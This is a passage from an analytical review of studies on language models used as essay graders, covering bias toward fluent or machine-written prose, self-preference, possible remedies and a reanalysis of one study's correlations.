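All six losses were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, only one of twelve was, a loss of 0.40 points when Qwen graded mathematics answers with second-language phrasing.

A d of 4.25 is extraordinarily high, but it reflects the consistency of Llama's deductions for informal language as much as their size. To calculate it, Jadhav and colleagues compared each essay with its own rewording and divided the average loss by the standard deviation of the losses, not of the scores. Since the grades are whole numbers, an average loss of 1.90 and a d of 4.25 are possible only if at least 16 of the 20 essays lost exactly two points. That looks more like a fixed deduction for slang than a fresh assessment of each argument.

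Each figure rests on only 20 essays, which the researchers wrote themselves. They describe no independent check that the reworded essays kept the whole argument, and slang can easily change an argument. "It'll def get quieter" is a stronger claim than "noise will probably fall", so a judge would be right to want more evidence for the first. Both models date from 2024 and gave one overall grade instead of a rating for logic.

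Jadhav and colleagues also didn't run the experiment without the instruction. They correctly conclude that prompting failed to prevent the bias, but their results can't show whether it reduced the bias. Without the instruction, Llama might have taken four points off the informal essays, or the same 1.90.

### A scoring system that hardly reacted to spelling

*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) reports a very different result. It examines the scoring of a situational judgement test, which describes a difficult situation and asks students how they would respond. In one example, two friends leading a group project disagree about how strict the schedule should be. The test measures skills such as collaboration, so writing quality should not affect the score.

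The scoring system first uses GPT-5 models to look for particular features in the response, such as a suggestion for resolving the conflict. It then weights those features with a regression formula to give a score from 1 to 5. The researchers fitted the formula using 26,571 responses and their human ratings. For the experiments, Walsh and Ivan altered 545 responses, averaging 54 words, and scored them again.

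To test spelling, they changed, deleted or inserted characters at random. When they edited 30% of the characters, the average score fell only from 3.11 to 2.98 (d = −0.11), even though words were as garbled as "speloiVg errgprs". At 40%, the text was close to gibberish and the average fell to 2.24.

To test whether vocabulary and sentence structure affect scores, the researchers had GPT-5 mini rewrite the responses at different reading levels. By a standard formula, the originals needed about ten and a half years of schooling to read, and the rewritten sets ranged from about three years to thirteen. Average scores stayed within 0.2 standard deviations of the original but rose almost steadily with reading level, from 2.89 for the simplest set to 3.22 for the most complex. The simplest versions were also about 12 words shorter than the originals, so some may have lost content.

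A system that gave every response a 3 would also ignore spelling, so Walsh and Ivan paired responses with the wrong questions. When the question was about a different skill, the average score fell to 1.69. Pasting a second copy of a whole response at the end, the kind of trick that had fooled e-rater, slightly lowered the score.

Both authors work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the test, so they had an interest in a good result. They acknowledge that they tested only one system on one test. Their results are also averages, which would stay the same if bad spelling raised half the scores by a point and lowered the rest by a point.

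### Why the results differ

The effect sizes exaggerate the conflict. Jadhav and colleagues divided by the spread of the losses, while Walsh and Ivan's figures are consistent with dividing by the spread of the scores, which is much larger. It is fairer to compare the losses as shares of each scale's range, which is nine points on a 1-to-10 scale and four on a 1-to-5 scale.

| Change | Judge | Share of the range lost |
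|---|---|---|
| Informal language in essays | Llama 3.3 | 21% |
| Informal language in essays | Qwen 2.5 | 13% |
| Mistakes in essays | Llama 3.3 | 7% |
| Mistakes in essays | Qwen 2.5 | 3% |
| 30% of characters altered | GPT-5 system | 3% |
| Simplest reading level | GPT-5 system | 6% |

Qwen and the GPT-5 system lost about the same share for mistakes, although the random edits were far more severe than ordinary errors. The large losses came from slang and second-language phrasing, which Walsh and Ivan did not test. One of their simplified responses reads "First they can make a simple plan with dates", which is plain but correct English. Part of the conflict may therefore come from the two studies changing different things.

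The task probably explains much of the rest. Jadhav and colleagues used the same models and instructions for every subject, yet only the essays lost many points. A model can check that x = 4 however the student writes it, but there is no correct answer to check an essay's overall quality against. The GPT-5 system also checks for specific things, such as whether a student suggests a way to settle a disagreement.

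The system's design may help too, because the regression can use only the features that the first stage reports. If none of those features concerns language, style can affect the score only by changing whether the model finds them. GPT-5 models are also newer than Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, and Walsh and Ivan cite earlier work in which more capable models handled typing errors better. Their short responses may also have provided less text from which to form an impression of the writer. Nobody has run both systems on the same texts, so it is unknown how much the model, length and design each contribute.

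The procedure for student essays resembles the one that failed. The model reads a whole essay and gives a single verdict, with only an instruction to ignore style. But the questions it answers are narrower than "how good is this essay?". Fluency may affect judgments of coherence less than judgments of validity, since a judge can point to two sentences that contradict each other, whereas deciding whether reasons are sufficient is closer to an overall impression.

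### From GPT-4 to newer judges

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), Hu, Gao and colleagues altered short texts such as summaries in 18 ways, each meant to worsen one quality. A model then rated the original and altered texts on 11 criteria, and the researchers checked whether only the relevant ratings fell.

GPT-3.5 often lowered its ratings for qualities that a change to the text shouldn't have affected. Spelling mistakes lowered its ratings for coherence, meaning how well the sentences fit together, by 1.16 points on average. Swapping the order of the sentences, which should have lowered those ratings, lowered them by only 0.15. Changing facts so that they conflicted with the source lowered the ratings for grammar by 2.78 points.

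GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at detecting relevant changes but worse at ignoring irrelevant ones. Hu and colleagues also told the models to rely only on the stated criterion, but saw "only slight and unstable improvements". The ratings followed a similar pattern even when the prompt left the criterion blank. This suggests that the models were using a general idea of good writing, which a definition in the prompt only partly replaced.

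Newer judges are better in some respects. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models of April 2026, and found very little preference for longer answers. But length is only one feature of style. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (not the paper on health questions with the same title) compares ways to reduce bias. In it, five models chose between pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bullet points and bold type.

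Soumik subtracted how often each model chose plain prose from how often it chose markdown, so 0 means no preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.68 and GPT-4o scored 0.10. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs preferred markdown 57% of the time, so readability doesn't explain most of the models' preference. Few students write in markdown, but chatbots often do. A teacher can remove the markdown symbols before the rating without changing the argument.

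Newer models aren't all better at ignoring style. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes one study in which larger reasoning models were more likely to mix up criteria. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had models decide what consumers should receive after complaining about a bank or other financial company. When a complaint was rewritten in the style of someone of a different age, education or social class, GPT-4o-mini changed its decision on whether to award money in 3.8% of comparisons, and GPT-5-mini did so in 6.3%. Each model judged its own set of rewrites, so the difference may not come from the models alone.

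A judge can also ignore changes in style because it ignores changes in general. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, which is close to the question of sufficiency in a validity rating. Three people had checked which edits made a claim go too far. The researchers set each judge's cut-off so that at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits, such as a more formal or casual tone. At those settings, the judges responded to only 32% of the edits that should have changed the verdict.

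Removing a cautious word such as "may" changed only 21% of verdicts, so a judge might easily miss the difference between "noise will probably fall here" and "noise will certainly fall here". Across all the meaningful edits, the share of verdicts that changed ranged from 9% for Llama 4 Scout to 56% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The test used single sentences, and one missing word would be harder to spot in an essay.

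### Asking about one criterion at a time

The simplest remedy is to rate each criterion in a separate call. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a judge's verdict on the same text can change for one criterion depending on which others are in the prompt. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls in its main tests, partly to avoid halo effects.

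Inoshita and colleagues already rate coherence and validity in separate calls. This keeps the criteria apart, but every call still includes the essay's prose, and Hu and colleagues found that models confused criteria even when asked about one at a time.

Another easy option is to have the model reason step by step before it decides. In Soumik's tests, this reduced the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. But combining it with a five-part rubric and reversing the order of the answers raised Claude's figure to 0.73. Hu and colleagues tried having a model list the faults before scoring, or check its own evaluation against the criterion. Both methods helped to varying degrees, but neither improved the results significantly overall.

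### Rewriting every essay in one plain style

A teacher could remove most differences in style instead of telling the judge to ignore them. One model rewrites every essay in the same plain style, and then another model, or a separate call to the first, rates the logic.

Priest tested this on 500 complaints, each already written in 36 versions that imitated different kinds of writer. GPT-4o-mini rewrote them all in plain, neutral and polite language, with the events in order. Before the rewriting, it treated complaints in a college-educated or wealthier style slightly more generously. The rewriting reduced the gap for education by 94% and the gap for social class by 87%. The model still responded almost as strongly to changes in the facts. A repeat with 100 of the complaints was too small to confirm the reductions.

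The same rewriting had a different effect on Jev, a model that returns probabilities for each possible decision. Two of its small gaps reversed, so it slightly favoured the styles of younger and less educated writers. Rewriting did not make either model's decisions on individual complaints clearly steadier. A judge that is sensitive to wording can also react to the new wording of a rewrite. Averaging decisions over three standard styles made the scores about a fifth steadier, partly because any average of three scores varies less than a single score.

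Rewriting might therefore remove the average penalty for second-language writers in a class without making any one student's rating more dependable.

Rewriting can also change the argument. Priest told the model to keep every fact, claim and request, including how certain each one was. Two other models then checked a sample of the rewrites. At least one of them reported an important change in 6.5% of the sample, but both did in only 0.2%, so the true rate is unclear. These checks covered facts, whereas a single connective can change an essay's logic. If a student writes "the council closed the street, noise fell", a rewriter may insert "so" between the two halves, which adds a causal claim.

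Even perfect rewriting would remove only the part of a score gap that comes from style. Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026), in *Content vs. Form*, had a model rewrite essays by American school students in several styles while keeping their arguments. They then predicted the rewrites' scores with formulas fitted to human marks. Richer students had scored 0.67 points higher than poorer ones on a 1-to-6 scale. Content accounted for 69% of the gap and style for 26%, or about 0.17 points. Those marks were for writing as a whole, and style should count for less in a rating of logic.

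### Judging only the extracted argument

A more drastic remedy is to have the judge rate a list of the essay's claims, reasons and evidence instead of the essay itself. One call to the model writes the list, and a separate call rates it. This removes most of the prose, but it may also remove some of the faults in the logic.

Models are good at identifying which side an argument supports, but that does not guarantee that they rate its strength accurately. In a check for *Belief Engine* (2026), a system for simulating debates, a model found an argument in 97 of 100 short texts and correctly identified which side it supported in 94 of them. It also split a fifth of the texts into several claims when there was only one. Its ratings of the arguments' strength barely correlated with human ratings of quality (r = 0.089).

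The main danger is that extraction will fill in premises the student left out. Many extraction methods do this on purpose, to make an argument easier to understand or test. Annotators gave the system in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) very good marks for its handling of unstated premises. This is a problem when judging logic, because supplying a missing premise can hide the gap in reasoning that the judge should find.

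*ReviewScore* (2025), which looks for mistaken criticisms in reviews of research papers, goes furthest. It reconstructs every argument as deductively valid and uses a logic program to confirm that the conclusion follows. For the argument from the mayor's bicycle, it would add the absurd premise that links the bicycle to the closure, and a judge that saw only this repaired version could score the argument 1.0 for validity instead of 0.0. The method suits its original purpose of checking whether each premise is true, where the added premise would be easy to spot.

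An extraction prompt for rating logic should therefore forbid additions or have the model label them. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) has suitable wording, but only in its later prompt for checking validity, which forbids the model to add, remove or rewrite premises. Its first prompt tells the model to add implicit ones. Copying the student's sentences would be the safest way to keep the model from repairing the argument, but it would also bring back the style that the extraction was supposed to remove.

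Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) offer a compromise in *Faithful or Fabricated?*. Their judge first writes short notes on each criterion, quoting the passages it relies on. It can't change the notes afterwards and must base its scores on them alone. With this method, judges of summaries were much less likely to be swayed by labels saying whether a language model had written the text. The method may help less with fluency, because a label is easier to separate from a text than its prose is. For essays, the notes would list contradictions and unsupported claims, and a teacher could check the quotations.

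### Adjusting the scores afterwards

Statistical adjustment corrects the scores without changing the essays or the prompt. The usual method is to measure some features of style, estimate how the score varies with them, and subtract the part of the score that those features predict. Soumik mentions a similar correction for length in comparisons of chatbots.

Kunievsky and Pertusi explain that adjusting for style is difficult because students who reason well often write well too. The adjustment removes real differences in content if the measures of style are too broad, and leaves some of the influence of style in place if they are too narrow.

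Suppose Q rises by 0.10 with each extra point for fluency across a class. Half of this might come from the judge's bias and half from better reasoning by the more fluent students. Subtracting 0.10 for each point would remove the bias but also take away 0.05 that those students had earned.

Rewriting a sample of essays to be more fluent, without changing their arguments, could separate the two. If a one-point gain in fluency then raises Q by 0.05, only 0.05 is bias, and the teacher can subtract that amount instead. This still corrects only the average effect. If a judge takes 0.5 off one badly written essay in ten and nothing off the others, adjusting all ten by 0.05 still leaves that one essay 0.45 too low.

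### A two-way test

Anyone who plans to use a judge can test it by changing only the prose of some essays, then only their logic, and comparing how the ratings respond. Chen and colleagues show why the test needs both halves. A judge that gives every essay 0.5 passes the prose half but fails the logic half, because its rating never changes. A judge that picks one of three levels at random would change its rating after two thirds of the logical edits, but also after two thirds of the prose edits.

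The versions below are invented, and the ratings are what a good judge of validity should give.

| Version | Change | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Noise will probably fall here, because it fell in 38 of 40 similar towns that closed their centres. | None | 1.0 |
| It'll prob get quieter here, cos it did in 38 of 40 towns like ours that shut their centres. | Prose | 1.0 |
| Noise will certainly fall here, because it fell in 38 of 40 similar towns that closed their centres. | Logic | 0.5 |
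| Noise will probably fall here, because rents rose in 38 of 40 similar towns that closed their centres. | Logic | 0.0 |

For a real test, a teacher would make such changes inside whole essays.

1. Choose essays on several topics, including some with good logic. An essay that already has 0.0 can't lose anything when its logic gets worse.
2. For each essay, write a version with different prose and the same argument. Use the kinds of variation that occur in the class, such as second-language phrasing, slang or a chatbot's polish.
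3. Write another version with one logical fault and otherwise similar prose. Contradictions test coherence, while irrelevant evidence or an overstated claim tests validity.
4. Have two people who don't know the purpose of each edit say whether the argument has changed, and drop any pair on which they disagree.
5. Rate every version in a separate call, and rate the unchanged essays twice.

The human check matters because edits that look harmless often change the claim. When Chen and colleagues had a model pad sentences with filler, it inserted phrases such as "as is well known", which add a new claim. The annotators thought about two thirds of the first batch of edits changed the original claim. Even after the researchers filtered out such phrases, people did not agree well enough about added length for the study to use it.

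The repeated ratings show how much the judge varies when nothing changes. If 8% of ratings change on a second run and 9% change after edits to the prose, the prose probably has little effect. If 30% change after the edits, the prose has a large effect.

It helps to record both the average change and the share of ratings that change. If worse prose lowers the validity rating by 0.15 on average and a planted fault lowers it by 0.30, the judge is reacting half as strongly to the prose as to the fault, which is too much for a rating of logic. That ratio depends on how serious the planted faults are. Priest found that three systems responded 49 to 387 times more strongly to facts than to style, but the changes to the facts were drastic, such as adding a documented bank error that had cost the customer money.

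Twenty essays are enough to detect a large penalty like Llama's, but not to rule out a small one. If none of 20 ratings changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 14%. With 60 essays, that upper limit falls to about 5%. A three-level scale can also hide small shifts. Where the provider reports the probability of each level, averaging the levels weighted by those probabilities gives a more sensitive test.

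Running the test twice, with and without the instruction to ignore fluency, would supply the comparison that Jadhav and colleagues left out. If the prose affects the ratings equally in both runs, the instruction has no effect and the teacher should try rewriting the essays. If the judge misses the planted faults, none of the remedies for style will make its ratings useful, and the teacher needs better criteria or a better model.

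## Whether AI-written essays still score higher

AI-written essays still scored higher than students' essays when fluency was left out of the criteria. Inoshita and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate 1,375 essays by middle and high school students and 1,000 written by AI, on two topics: car-free cities and the US Electoral College. The AI essays had an average Q of 0.998, and the students' essays averaged 0.609. The students did worst on validity, with an average of about 0.50.

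The AI essays averaged 0.998 on Q, which moves in steps of 0.25. The published average and standard deviation are consistent with seven of the 1,000 AI essays losing a quarter of a point and the rest losing nothing. This uniformity also inflates the effect size. The reported Cohen's d is 3.6, but dividing the gap of 0.389 by the students' standard deviation alone gives about 2.8, which is still very large.

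### Three explanations

The AI essays may score higher because their arguments are better. If so, experts who don't know who wrote each essay should also prefer the logic of the AI essays, and the gap should remain when the same arguments are rewritten in different prose.

Fluency may still affect the ratings, as it did with other judges told to ignore it. If so, polishing a student's sentences without changing the argument should raise Q, whether a person or a model does it.

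Alternatively, the judge may favour text like its own. If so, the size of the gap should depend on which model does the judging, and editing by a human should raise a student's score less than editing by a model.

All three could be true at once, and the published results don't show which ones are. Inoshita and colleagues report no expert ratings of the essays' logic. In the revised version of their paper, they also disclose that they generated some of the AI essays with GPT-4.1-mini, the same model they used as the judge, because the public dataset AIDE had too few.

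GPT-4.1-mini probably wrote almost all of the AI essays that it then judged, though the first study doesn't give the number. A follow-up, *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026), describes the public AIDE file as containing 1,375 student essays and only three by AI. If the first study drew on the same file, GPT-4.1-mini wrote about 997 of the 1,000 AI essays.

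Selection may have widened the gap too. Filtering removed implausible AI essays, while the students' weakest essays stayed in. Even if the AI essays in the collection argue better, a typical AI essay might have a smaller advantage.

### What human experts make of AI essays

People who mark AI essays without knowing their source give them good marks. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) had ten models write 200 essays each on two GRE topics. Professional GRE raters and e-rater scored the essays from 0 to 6. The table gives the average scores for six of the models.

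| Writer | Human raters | e-rater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Llama 1 13B | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

On the GRE scale, 4 means a competent analysis and 5 a generally thoughtful, well-developed one. The best models of 2024 therefore wrote good essays by expert standards, which supports the view that some of the gap in Q is deserved. But the raters gave the top mark to only 6.5% of the essays by GPT-4o and Gemini, whereas GPT-4.1-mini found no faults in more than 99% of the AI essays in the other study. The two scales aren't directly comparable, because a perfect Q requires only an argument without noticeable faults. The GRE marks also cover writing as a whole, and they don't show how the same experts would have compared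 AI essays with school students' essays.

The last row of the table shows how much good language can raise the score of a bad essay. Human raters gave none of the Llama 1 essays more than 4, but e-rater gave a third of them 5 or 6. Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, explains that e-rater's weights come from human essays and inflate the scores of AI essays, which can be well written but poorly reasoned. Hao, who works for ETS, argues that AI has changed the assumptions behind such systems, not that e-rater is flawed.

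E-rater scores language by design, so its generous scores for AI essays don't prove that an LLM judge told to ignore fluency would be as generous. But they do show that AI essays can lead in language by much more than they lead in overall quality, and any judge that counts language will reward that lead.

### Student essays after a rewrite

The follow-up study by Inoshita and colleagues comes closer to testing whether prose explains the gap, although they designed it to find out whether AI makes essays more alike. GPT-5-mini rewrote each of the 1,375 student essays in three ways and wrote another 1,375 from scratch. GPT-5 then rated every essay three times.

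| Essays | Argument depth (1–5) | Cohesion (1–5) | Overall quality (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' originals | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.69 |
| AI, from scratch | 3.37 | 4.11 | 4.34 |
| Rewritten: "improve" the essay | 3.04 | 4.09 | 4.55 |
| Rewritten: strengthen the argument | 3.36 | 3.99 | 4.23 |
| Rewritten: "in your own way" | 3.05 | 4.15 | 4.74 |

A simple request to improve the essay, keeping its topic and general direction, raised the overall quality score of students' essays from 2.69 to 4.55, above that of the essays the AI had written alone. If the students' essays had originally scored lower mostly because of weak arguments, the rewriting must have fixed those arguments. It may have done so in part, because the ratings for argument depth also rose.

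One prompt asked for rewrites with a stronger argument structure, including added counterarguments and rebuttals. Of the three sets of essays, GPT-5 rated these highest for depth but lowest for overall quality. The overall rating seems to have depended on something other than the argument, and smooth prose is an obvious candidate.

Another result supports this. When the researchers sorted the student essays into thirds by cohesion (the logical connections within and between paragraphs), the bottom third averaged 2.09 and the top third 3.49. After they asked GPT-5-mini to improve the essays, the averages were 4.07 and 4.12. Either GPT-5-mini improved the weakest essays enough to match the strongest, or its polished writing kept GPT-5 from detecting the remaining difference.

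Unlike Q, these ratings took language into account, and GPT-5 was not told to ignore fluency in the overall mark. Nobody checked whether the rewritten essays kept the students' reasoning. GPT-5 was also judging prose written by a smaller model from the same family, so familiarity could explain some of the gain.

### Self-preference and predictable text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate text from itself or similar models above its merit. One proposed mechanism is that judges like text they find predictable. Researchers measure this by perplexity, which summarises the probabilities that a model gives to all the tokens of a text. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

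perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Low perplexity means that the model gives the tokens of a text high probability on average. If the two tokens of a phrase have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the perplexity is 1/√(0.5 × 0.125) = 4. If a misspelling lowers the second probability to 0.005, the perplexity rises to 20. A single mistake raises the perplexity of a whole essay far less, but student essays contain many mistakes.

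A model's own output tends to have low perplexity because the model builds it from tokens to which it assigns high probability. According to Inoshita and colleagues, Wataoka and others found in 2024 that GPT-4 gave significantly higher scores to text with lower perplexity. On this account, a judge can favour its own writing without recognising it. Spiliopoulou and colleagues cite another 2024 study, which examined whether models that can identify their own output also favour it more.

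Predictability is hard to tell apart from fluency because the two overlap. A misspelt, ungrammatical essay is both less fluent and less predictable. The two differ only in prose that is fluent but surprising, such as a good columnist's, or clumsy in a way the model can easily predict.

The effect may have been weaker than usual in the essays that GPT-4.1-mini judged, because the models wrote them at high temperatures (1.0 to 1.6). The essays were probably still more predictable than the students', but Inoshita and colleagues did not measure this, though they could have with any open model. Zhong and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to measure the perplexity of essays from all ten of their writers, because perplexity is a good clue that a text is machine-written.

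### Separating favouritism from merit

If a model's own essays were the best in a collection, it would score them highest whether or not it was biased. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou and colleagues use human ratings as a measure of merit to distinguish bias from accurate judgment.

Nine models answered 596 prompts, which asked questions or requested summaries, and then judged all 5,364 answers. Three trained people rated each answer for the same six qualities. The researchers then fitted a regression for the judges' scores. In a simplified form, it is

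judge's score = a + b × human score + c (own answers only) + f (other answers from its family)

Here a is the judge's baseline, b is how closely its scores follow the human ratings, c is self-preference, and f is the extra score it gives to models from the same developer's family. In the paper's illustration, a is 0, b is 0.8 and c is 0.25. If two answers each have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 to another model's answer and 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 to its own.

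Real judges varied in how they scored their own answers. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own, while two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, especially on faithfulness to the source. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, but the Llama and Mistral judges didn't.

The measured self-preference was small, comparable to a difference of 0.02 between two models' scores on a scale from 0 to 1. A difference of that size can change a ranking when all the models score above 0.9, but it is about a twentieth of the 0.389 gap in Q. In the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-preference was strongest for factual accuracy, which is not part of Q.

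All the answers came from language models, so the study can't show how much a judge favours machine prose over a teenager's. Scores were also high for every model, which left little room for favouritism to raise them. The study could also overstate self-preference. All three human raters agreed 81% of the time, but if their ratings miss some real differences in quality, the regression may attribute those differences to self-preference. The results still held when the researchers replaced the human ratings with those of judges from other families, and when they removed the two weakest models' answers.

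### Several graders, the same essays

If self-preference explained most of the AI essays' lead, a judge should score other models' essays much lower than its own. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (Oketch, Lalor and colleagues, 2025) has the figures to check this. Its judges scored essays by people, mostly school students and learners of English, and essays by several models that had answered the same prompts. Five of the models both wrote and judged essays. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each row is one judge.

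| Judge | GPT-4's essays | GPT-4o's | Llama 3's | Qwen 2.5's | DeepSeek-R1's | People's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

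The judges scored the machine essays above the human ones in 24 of the 25 comparisons, and the exception was Llama 3's score for Qwen's essays. Only Llama 3 and Qwen rated their own essays highest, and DeepSeek-R1 rated its own lowest of the five models.

The table also allows a rough estimate of self-preference. Before rounding, the five scores that judges gave their own essays average 0.684, and the 20 scores they gave other models' essays average 0.657. Each average includes every model equally often as writer and as judge, so differences in writing quality and strictness largely cancel out. The difference of 0.027 is close to the self-preference figure from *Play Favorites*. The gap between machine and human essays was larger, with machine essays averaging 0.15 more.

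A judge's preference for its own text does not explain most of that lead. The machine essays may be better written. The judges that matched human marks most closely on human essays broadly agreed on which models wrote best, which is easier to explain if they were responding to something in the essays. Or the judges may all give higher marks to the prose of language models in general, since these models learn from much the same text. Oketch and colleagues have no human marks for the machine essays, so their figures are consistent with both explanations. The judges also scored overall quality and were not told to leave out fluency.

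*When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation* (Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, shows that the lead can disappear or reverse with a different grader. The team trained seven graders on essays that people had written and marked, then compared the graders' scores for human essays and essays by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, adjusting for length.

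Whether GPT-3.5 or human essays scored higher depended on the grader, even though the essays were the same. BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models that had already learned from large collections of text, scored the GPT-3.5 essays higher. BERT gave them an average of about 0.78, against 0.68 for the human essays. Graders that relied on word lists and sentence measurements scored the human essays 10–15% higher, and two simpler neural networks scored them 26–32% higher.

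BERT and RoBERTa were the most accurate of the seven on human essays, so perhaps their scores for the GPT essays were accurate too. Bevilacqua and colleagues also suggest that familiarity may explain the preference, because these two graders and the GPT models had learned from some of the same sources, including Wikipedia. They found that the two graders gave more attention to some words that appeared only in the GPT essays. The graders' preference was also weaker for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. If the preference reflected quality alone, we would expect GPT-4 to gain more, as it did slightly with the human raters of GRE essays.

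Inoshita and colleagues cite this work as evidence that scoring by LLMs favours GPT's text. But the work used BERT and RoBERTa, which are much smaller than current LLMs and learned to reproduce human marks instead of following a prompt. It therefore doesn't show whether a model told to rate only logic would favour GPT's text.

### What the −0.67 correlation means

Q and claim rarity (how unusual an essay's claims are) had a correlation of −0.67. Inoshita and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which original claims make it harder to keep an argument logical. But the AI essays had high Q and common claims, so pooling them with student essays would produce a negative correlation even if the two scores were unrelated within each group.

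The published figures are enough to work out how strong that correlation would be.

| | Number | Mean Q (SD) | Mean claim rarity (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,375 | 0.609 (0.141) | 0.170 (0.076) |
| AI | 1,000 | 0.998 (0.021) | 0.037 (0.025) |

The correlation between two scores is their covariance, which measures how they vary together, divided by the product of their standard deviations. We assume that Q and claim rarity are unrelated within each group.

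1. Students make up 0.579 of the essays and AI 0.421. The product of these shares is 0.2438.
2. The groups differ by 0.389 on Q and by −0.133 on claim rarity. The covariance is 0.2438 × 0.389 × (−0.133) = −0.0126.
3. The variance of Q has two parts. The variance within the groups averages 0.579 × 0.141² + 0.421 × 0.021² = 0.0117. The difference between them adds 0.2438 × 0.389² = 0.0369. The total is 0.0486, so the standard deviation is 0.220.
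4. The same steps for claim rarity give 0.0036 + 0.0043 = 0.0079, and a standard deviation of 0.089.
5. The correlation is −0.0126 / (0.220 × 0.089) = −0.64.

The difference between students and AI alone would therefore produce a correlation of −0.64, if the reported correlation covers both groups together. Inoshita and colleagues don't say whether it does, but the same calculation also comes close to the reported correlations for the other parts of the originality score.

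| Correlation of Q with | From the group difference alone | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claim rarity | −0.64 | −0.67 |
| Evidence rarity | −0.48 | −0.50 |
| Structural rarity | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Cognitive depth | 0.01 | −0.08 |

Four close matches would be an odd coincidence if the correlations came from student essays alone. If the groups were pooled, a correlation of only about −0.09 among the students would be enough to turn −0.64 into −0.67. Claim rarity would then account for less than 1% of the variation in students' Q. A real trade-off should be visible among writers of the same kind, but here it is barely visible. Random error in the ratings could hide part of a trade-off, but the reported figure is not good evidence that original students argue less logically.

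It is poor evidence of belief bias for the same reason. If the judge had been rejecting arguments because their conclusions were unfamiliar, students with unusual claims should have lost more.

Cognitive depth, which rewards longer chains of reasoning and answers to objections, is the only part where the difference between students and AI explains none of the correlation with Q. To produce the reported −0.08, depth and Q would need a correlation of around −0.25 among the students, meaning that those who developed their arguments further would have tended to get slightly lower ratings for logic. This could be because longer arguments have more places to go wrong, or because the judge mistakes conceded objections for contradictions. Publishing the correlations separately for students and AI would show whether the pattern is real.

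### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these studies varies the argument and the prose independently. Researchers could do that by collecting arguments from students and from AI, then writing up each one in the prose of a student, a professional editor and a model. The editor's version is fluent but not machine-written, so comparing it with the student's version measures the effect of fluency, and comparing it with the model's measures the effect of familiarity.

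The table starts from the published averages of about 0.61 and 1.00 and shows the average Q to expect if each explanation alone were true.

| Argument by | Prose by | Better arguments | Fluency | Familiar prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Student | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Student | Editor | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Student | AI | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AI | Student | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| AI | Editor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
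| AI | AI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In real results, the gap would probably have more than one cause. If the students' arguments scored 0.61 in their own prose, 0.70 in the editor's and 0.75 in the model's, and the AI arguments scored 1.00 in the model's prose, fluency would account for 0.09 of the 0.39 gap, familiarity for 0.05, and the arguments for the remaining 0.25.

The model that wrote the AI prose, another from its family and some from other developers should each rate every version. If only the first two score the AI prose above the editor's, the cause is self-preference. If all of them do, the preference is for machine prose in general. Where a provider reports token probabilities, the researchers could also check whether each judge's preference correlates with perplexity.

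At least two experts should rate the logic of the same versions, without knowing where any argument or prose came from. Each expert should see only one version of an argument, so that remembering a clearer version doesn't help them follow another. Experts may also be swayed by good prose or guess that a model wrote it, so their ratings of AI arguments in student prose are especially useful. If those arguments still score well above the students' own, the AI essays deserve much of their lead.

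The people who write the new versions must not improve the arguments, and separate checkers would need to compare the versions to see whether any reasons were added or lost. When almost every AI essay gets 1.00, better prose can't raise the score, so the collection should include AI arguments with real gaps. A five-level scale would also leave more room for scores to differ than a three-level one.

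A much simpler test could come first. Two teachers could mark the logic of 50 student essays and 50 AI essays from the existing collection, using the same two criteria as GPT-4.1-mini and without knowing who or what wrote each one. This would show whether people's scores also differ by something close to 0.39, though it would not separate the effect of fluency from that of familiarity.

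## How reliable the ratings are

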